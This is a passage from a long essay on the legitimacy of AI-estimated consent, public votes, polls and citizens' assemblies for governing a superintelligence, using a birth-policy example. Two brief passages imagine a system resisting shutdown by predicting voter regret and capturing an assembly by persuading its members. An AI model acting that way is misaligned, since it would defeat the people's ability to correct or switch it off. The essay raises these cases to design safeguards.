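Later results were less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate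 politics. The two results need not conflict, because predicting answers to familiar survey questions is easier than predicting reactions to something new, as a proposal from a superintelligence would be.

Errors also differ by country. *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. Newer models may do better, but a worldwide estimate would need separate checks in each country, and the countries with the least data for these checks often have the highest birth rates.

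Simulating more people does not fix such errors. With a million simulated voters, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.1 percentage points. If the model overestimates support for V by 3 points, the estimate will be 52 percent when true support is 49, and the small margin of error will make it look extremely precise.

A model can get the total right while misjudging nearly half the individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people support V, and the model also predicts 60 supporters but picks them at random. On average, it will classify 52 percent of the people correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). That might be enough to forecast a referendum, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that any particular woman had agreed to anything. And if simulated people vary too little, the estimate will miss people with unusual and intense wishes, such as a couple who want nine children, whom a majority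 is most likely to override.

A simulated assembly would probably reject the case for anti-natalism, because the model would have learned from people who mostly reject it. Metzinger's system would reply that the model had also learned those people's existence bias. A simulation that corrected for the bias would no longer imitate human deliberation, and it would depend on someone's judgment about which human attitudes are mistakes.

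### Whether hypothetical consent authorizes anything

Even if the estimate is perfect and the system knows that a woman would agree to option C after full reflection, she has not actually agreed to it. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

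His example is a painting whose owner does not know on Monday that it is valuable and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns its value. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. A defender of CEV can reply that Monday's owner was ignorant, whereas CEV uses what people would want if they knew more. But even if a better-informed owner would sell the painting, his friends would have a reason to inform him and still no right to take it.

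Dworkin thought that imagining an agreement could draw attention to reasons for thinking a rule fair, and that those reasons would then justify the rule. If the woman would accept a cap after learning about a water shortage, the shortage may be a reason for a cap, but her hypothetical acceptance is not a further reason. The system can tell her about the shortage.

Doctors sometimes act on what an unconscious patient would want, because they cannot ask her, she may die if they wait, and she can tell them afterward if they were wrong. Yudkowsky compares CEV to emergency first aid, and nobody would insist on a referendum before the system deflected an asteroid about to hit the Earth. A policy on births meets none of the doctors' three conditions. The system can ask people, a year's delay would rarely be disastrous unless one accepts anti-natalist premises, and a woman who becomes too old to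 have children while a cap is in force cannot regain the chance by objecting.

Anti-natalists raise their own consent problem, since nobody agrees to be born. Some philosophers answer that many people approve of having been created, and that respect for this attitude can make creating them permissible even if their lives contain more bad than good. Unlike hypothetical consent, this approval is an attitude people actually hold, but it comes too late to be consent, and Metzinger's system would attribute it to bias. If hypothetical consent is too weak to authorize a cap, though, parents cannot use it to justify a birth either. They would have to appeal to their own freedom and to the life the child is likely to have.

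### Using an estimate in a real vote

An estimate of what people would want can be useful without having the authority of a vote. Tech Policy Press's *To make sure AI advances democracy, first ask who does it serve* holds that democracy gets its legitimacy from how people decide, and that AI should augment human deliberation but never replace it. Estlund would add that the quality of the decisions also matters, and an estimate might improve that quality.

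For example, the system might predict that 55 percent of people will vote for V now but only 40 percent will still support it after living with it for three years. Officials could then shorten the first term of the payments and schedule an early second vote. Estimates could also draw attention to people the ballot misses, such as children and adults without identity papers, if their likely views differ sharply from the voters'.

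Publishing an estimate before the vote would be risky, because people might adopt the opinion the system attributed to their wiser selves. Yudkowsky worried about this and thought CEV should not argue with people or even display its reasoning, since people who relied on their extrapolated volitions for answers might stop working out their own. But hiding the reasoning would also prevent people from challenging it.

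Before each vote, the system could give human officials a sealed prediction to open after the count. If its predictions came within one percentage point of the result in 20 votes in a row, people would have good evidence that it could predict their decisions. It would be harder to get evidence that it could predict what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The system could predict how a group's views would change after a month of studying the evidence, and the group could then do the studying to check the prediction, but no such test could cover a thousand years of reflection.

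Voters might eventually trust the estimates enough to let a prediction of regret delay an action. They could reasonably refuse to let an estimate start an action, however accurate earlier estimates had been. They would also need to exempt any vote to switch the system off from these delays, since otherwise the system could keep itself running by predicting that voters would regret switching it off.

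## What large public votes and assemblies on technology have shown

Nobody has held a vote of all humanity, but two internet organizations have held worldwide votes, AI companies have asked samples of the public how their models should behave, and a hundred people drawn by lot have deliberated on the world's behalf. Although none of the participants decided anything about births or a superintelligence, these efforts are the best evidence of what happens when an organization asks the world a question and whether it accepts the answer.

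### ICANN's election of 2000

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a nonprofit that oversees the internet's system of names and addresses. In October 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, one for each region. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, anyone with an email address and a verifiable physical address could join the electorate for free. Applicants registered online, then had to activate their membership with a code that ICANN sent by post, which made it harder to vote under several names.

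Afzali (2000) reported in *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* that 158,000 people registered, when ICANN had expected about 10,000. ICANN (2000) counted just over 76,000 who activated their membership, of whom 34,035 voted. ICANN described this as a turnout of close to 45 percent, compared with the usual 13 to 18 percent in private elections of this kind. Of the 158,000 who registered, about 22 percent voted. There were roughly 400 million internet users in the world at the time, so about one in 12,000 voted.

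Voters ranked the candidates, and ICANN eliminated the weakest and transferred their votes until someone had a majority. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) lists 1,075, 771 and 725 votes for the leading candidates in North America. With so few voters, a small organized group could win a seat. Karl Auerbach, a fierce critic of ICANN, won the North American seat. The magazine *Der Spiegel* had urged Germans to register, and a spokesman for a German hackers' club won the European seat.

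Observers from the Carter Center (2000) called ICANN's election reasonably free, open and competitive, despite serious technical problems with registration. The result was binding, since all five winners joined the board. But they were a minority there, and one of them, Auerbach, had to sue ICANN before he could inspect its records. The *Interim Report* (2001) by NAIS, a group of researchers who studied the election, noted deep confusion about whom ICANN was supposed to represent. In 2002, ICANN's board abolished direct elections, and it has not held one since.

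### Facebook's 30 percent condition

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its rules. If a proposed change drew more than 7,000 comments, the company put it to a vote. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of active users took part and advisory otherwise.

In December 2012, Facebook proposed to share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram, and to abolish its user voting system. Users had to accept or reject the changes as a package. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88 percent voted against. The vote would have been binding only if about 300 million of Facebook's roughly one billion users had taken part, but turnout was less than 0.07 percent. Facebook went ahead with the changes.

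This was a veto vote with a turnout quorum, so users who liked the changes could help defeat the veto by not voting. Even a 1 percent quorum would not have saved the veto, though, because it would have required 10 million votes, about 15 times the number cast.

Both organizations could abolish their votes because they had created them. A worldwide vote on a superintelligence's powers would need protection against this. If the system or its owners could end the voting whenever turnout was low, they could wait for a question that interested few people and then end it.

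### Asking the public how machines should behave

The largest public exercise on machine ethics was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the results of almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. On average, visitors preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

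The strength of these preferences varied across the three clusters into which Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries: Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many countries in Asia and the Middle East. The preference for sparing women was stronger in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries. Visitors chose whether to take part, and young, educated men were overrepresented, so the differences are only rough evidence about whole countries.

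Millions of people took part, but the results were not binding. A German ethics commission had already decided in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose victims by age or sex, and it thought nobody should put that question to a vote. Its rule contradicts one of the most popular preferences in the data, and it is probably better than a rule based on that preference.

AI companies have since asked smaller groups about language models:

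| Exercise | Who took part | How they were chosen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Sample meant to resemble US adults | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude |
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Samples in each region | Advice to Meta |
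| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Samples in each country | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in many countries | Online recruitment | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Volunteers among its users | Published findings |

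The 2023 experiment is the clearest case of public input changing a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for their behavior. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to get a list from the public. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The organizers kept the statements that had broad support across groups with different opinions and turned them into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own list.

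The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on nine measures. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from this research to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.

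The organizers' method for finding agreement left out the hardest questions. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list had no principle on that. This is often harmless for a chatbot, which can describe both views. But most of the statements people would need to vote on about births are divisive, so this method would exclude them.

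OpenAI's 2025 exercise started from the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Participants ranked several possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its own rules. The two agreed in most cases. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff drafted changes and decided which to adopt. They adopted some that clarified the rules but did not adopt others, such as letting models write political messages tailored to individuals. An earlier program, in 2023, funded ten teams to invent ways of collecting public input. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, recalls advising that program and writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

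The Collective Intelligence Project has since run a series of Global Dialogues, in which roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. The United Nations' similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and has a different purpose. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign started in 2026, aims to connect citizens to the UN process. In July it published recommendations for including ordinary people in the next UN dialogue, and in September it was still designing the community assemblies through which they would take part.

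In all of these exercises, the company or the organizers decided what to do with the answers. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes grading such efforts mainly by how much power an organization hands over, from only listening to the public to having to do what it decides. Most of the exercises above would be near the bottom of this scale. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that many of the people involved sincerely believe in these efforts, and so rejects the cynical view that they are just for show. But it accepts that the companies' need for profit helps explain why so little comes of them.

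Even Anthropic, which had the most encouraging result, went back to writing its own rules. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

### The Habermas Machine

A company can also use AI to help people agree with one another instead of collecting their separate opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair discussion can lead people to agreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain and reported the results in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

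1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from their opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings with a voting rule.
4. The participants see the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system revises the statement in the same way, and the participants say which version they prefer.

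The researchers also asked some participants to write statements as human mediators. Other participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. After the process, a measure of agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. On a question that split people evenly, this is like four people in 100 changing sides. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its size alone would have.

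The researchers then repeated the exercise with about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population, and again found more agreement afterward. This is a useful check, but the same team ran it in the same country. The machine also does not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

In 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues put a related method to a harder test, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*. They combined language models, online discussion and a ranking rule that favors statements with support on both sides. During the war in Gaza, about 138 participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 percent of each side supported. However, the participants had already chosen to work for peace, so the result provides little evidence about whether other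 Israelis and Palestinians would agree.

For a decision on births, the danger is that people may agree on wording but not on what to do. A skillful mediator could probably write a sentence on "respect for families and for future generations" that both a Catholic and an anti-natalist would sign, but they would still disagree about option V, the voluntary payments. The machine would be more useful for drafting compromises for people to vote on, such as payments that rise with income.

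### Assemblies of citizens

In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague, and eminent scientists disagreed in public. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. City officials chose the members rather than drawing them by lot.

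Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge residents with no training in biology heard evidence for months, then recommended allowing recombinant DNA research under safeguards similar to those scientists had proposed at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The city made their recommendations law in 1977. Observer credits these clear rules with making Cambridge a center of the biotechnology industry. The rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT were already there and might have attracted the same companies without them. Better evidence for the value of such assemblies is that the residents reached a decision that experts found sensible, and that it was binding.

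The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to bring together a representative sample of the world's population to discuss climate change. Its organizers picked 100 points on a map by a lottery that favored more populous places. Local groups near each point then recruited several volunteers, often in the street, and a second lottery chose one person from each place so that the group would resemble humanity in age, sex, education and views on climate change. India and China each had about 18 members. The members met online for 68 hours over about three months, with interpreters, and received help with internet access and payment for their time.

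The assembly's members wrote a declaration, which the organizers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. No government had promised to follow it, and few people outside the field heard of it. But the assembly showed that farmers and shopkeepers who shared no language, some of whom could not read, could discuss a difficult subject for weeks and agree on a text.

Official backing does not guarantee influence either. In 2019, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly selected citizens "without filter". He immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others. When the citizens met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

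The organizers of the Global Assembly have been trying to make it permanent. Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (March 2025) that a lasting institution was being set up, again starting with climate, and argued that it could take up AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had outlined how an AI version might work, with a core assembly chosen by lot and many community assemblies that people organize themselves.

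*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, where slowness is an advantage, but not to diagnosing urgent technical faults. On this view, an assembly could debate whether paying people to have fewer children is acceptable. If the system sent the payments to the wrong village, engineers should find out why.

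### Landemore's plan for a consultation run by AI companies

In August 2026, the magazine Noema published Landemore's proposal that AI companies should host a global deliberation on AI. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but she doubts there is time. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reported around a billion monthly users in 2026, and no government has ever been able to ask so many people a question in the same week. She therefore proposes three stages:

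- **A consultation by chatbot.** Within months, AI models would ask people what they want the technology to do and what it should never do, and draft a short statement that most of them could accept. Results by region would show where people disagree.
- **Live discussion online.** People would talk to one another, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the draft.
- **Assemblies and referendums.** Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which the UN might convene, could then ratify, change or replace the text.

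Landemore concedes that a document based on a large but unrepresentative part of humanity would have "limited legitimacy". She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the constitutions. The comparison works for a statement of principles that people can amend, but it works badly for limits on births because a later correction would come too late for some people.

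She also accepts that AI models are not neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualistic than any society on Earth. If such a model summarized humanity's views on family size, it might recast a billion people's religious reasons as personal choice. Several models working together might leave a clearer record of how they reached the draft, but a few companies would still control them all.

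The result would not be binding law. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. She suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. But the most likely enforcers of those penalties are the governments and companies that the document is supposed to restrain.

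In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a more concrete answer to the enforcement problem, though only for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would take a three-month course and then choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Participation would be voluntary, but few companies would want to give up the government as a customer. The council could only select from other people's drafts, and a government agency would vet both the drafts and the course, so others would control much of the council's agenda.

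### The Landemore-Tang proposal on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed an assembly with a narrower task in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that the industry should slow the most advanced work. Landemore and Tang argue that agreeing is not enough, because two races reinforce each other. Each company fears its competitors, and the United States and China fear each other. American companies also use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

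Landemore and Tang think such a race is a "stag hunt", after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat for days, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

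Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6, and slowing down while somebody else races at 0. It should slow down if it is more than 60 percent sure that everyone else will. If there are five other companies and each is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The company therefore races, even though it would prefer a shared slowdown. If better monitoring raises each company's reliability to 95 percent, the chance rises to 77 percent and the company slows down without being forced to.

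The proposal therefore relies on assurance instead of coercion and does not call for a world government. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Independent evaluators with access like an employee's could provide the verification, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. But evaluators who are hired by a company and judge it by its own thresholds cannot reassure its competitors, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to be the witness, because it would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

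The idea of choosing the assembly's members by lot goes back to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested adding an assembly of people from all over the world to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with it. That assembly would have had legal power over one company, while an assembly that acts as a witness has no such power over anyone. If a witness assembly found that a company had broken its promise, the other companies and governments would have to respond, and the easiest response would be to start racing again.

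An assembly's authority would also depend on the evaluators, because a member such as a farmer from Uttar Pradesh cannot inspect a training run and would have to trust somebody who can. She would add independence, since she has no shares in OpenAI and no career in Beijing to protect. That would be valuable if governments let her stay independent, but some members would come from countries that could punish them or their families for what they said.

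The argument also fails if a player really prefers the hare. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Someone who believes this values the lead more than the shared slowdown, so assurance would not change his mind. The same month, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

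Setting a pace is simpler than setting limits for a superintelligence. The assembly would have to judge whether people were moving too fast, and it could correct a mistake by speeding up later. Still, an assembly that had done this for years might be the natural body to prepare a vote on whether to build a superintelligence.

### The superintelligence statement and its poll

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, with "strong public buy-in" as one of two conditions for lifting it. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

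The institute published a poll of American adults along with it. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting 5 from 100, which counts people with no opinion as opponents. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said that developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did", although the poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity.

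Other polls find that Americans are worried, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Hendrix compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If permission to act required approval from two thirds of the public, some of these polls would meet the threshold and others would not, perhaps even if the same people answered all of them.

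Even a better-worded poll would not be an authorization. Respondents know that nothing will happen as a result of their answers, so they have little reason to study the question or worry about being wrong. Opponents have no campaign beforehand in which to make their case. Most people are never asked, and the pollster chooses the question without being accountable to anyone. No rule determines what follows from the result. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as giving only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals.

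In the United States, a policy can have broad public support and still be hard to pass into law. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Wiblin noted in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if these slowed development. But a strong law would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. This gap between opinion and law is partly a fault in American democracy and partly due to the ordinary work of turning public opinion into a rule with definitions, exceptions and penalties.

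A poll is more useful as evidence against a claim of public consent than as evidence for one. If 64 percent of people say that nobody should build superintelligence yet, a developer can hardly claim to have the public's permission. A poll with 64 percent in favor would show that a vote was worth holding, but the developer would still have to hold it. Aguirre's list of demands, published in September 2026, included licensing, liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous research, but not a public vote.

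### Ballots, polls and assemblies compared

Each of these methods is better than the others at something:

| | Worldwide ballot | Poll | Assembly chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every registered adult has one vote | A small chance of being asked | A tiny chance of a large say |
| Information | As much as each voter seeks out | Little beyond the question | Weeks of evidence and discussion |
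| Turnout | May be very low, and opponents can exploit that | Many people refuse to answer | Most people who are invited decline |
| Cost | $10 billion for 5 billion voters at $2 each | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars per country | Probably a few million dollars |
| Easiest way to capture it | Mass persuasion, false names, control of the options | Choice of wording | Choice of briefings, pressure on members |

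A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat in the assembly, but only the people drawn get to take part. With 100 seats and 5 billion adults, that chance is one in 50 million. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore of "wringing the democracy out" of the democratic idea, because her plans to replace elected politicians would also take power from voters. Her defenders can reply that one vote among 5 billion is not much power either, but everyone can cast that vote and argue about it with their neighbors, while most people will never know anyone who sat in the assembly.

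A small assembly can also get the answer wrong by chance. Suppose 55 percent of the world's adults would oppose option V if they all studied it as carefully as the members do. If an assembly has 100 members chosen purely at random, there is about a 13 percent chance that fewer than half of them would oppose it. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below one in 1,000. A group that makes up 1 percent of humanity would have no members in about 37 percent of 100-member assemblies. Organizers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups should get them.

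People who accept an invitation to an assembly differ from those who decline, and quotas for age and education correct only some of this. If the topic is births, a mother of six may be unable to leave home for a week, while a man with strong views about population may be eager to attend. Good organizers reduce the problem by paying members and providing childcare. To vote in a ballot, the mother needs only an hour and perhaps someone to watch her children.

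If the vote is about a superintelligence, the most important difference between a mass ballot and an assembly may be how easily the system could capture each one. It could win over a 100-member assembly by persuading 51 people, whose names and histories it would probably know. Winning a worldwide ballot by persuasion would require talking to a large part of humanity, and many people would notice. But organizers can keep 100 people away from the system and give them human advisers for three months, which they can't do for 5 billion.

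The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to assemblies on different grounds. It argues that research on AI and democracy has focused on random selection and deliberation and neglected the lasting groups through which people act together. Once an assembly disbands, no group remains to complain if the government ignores it, whereas a union or a church would still exist. The members of the French convention could only give the government a low grade, but a party with a million voters could have threatened it with defeat.

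These methods can be combined. Pollsters could first find out which questions about births people disagree on. An assembly could then hear evidence and write the options, so that neither the system nor any government controlled the wording. The whole electorate could then vote on them. Ireland followed roughly this order before its 2018 abortion referendum. For a worldwide vote, the assembly's draft should go to the ballot unchanged, because governments could otherwise alter it, as the French government altered its citizens' proposals.
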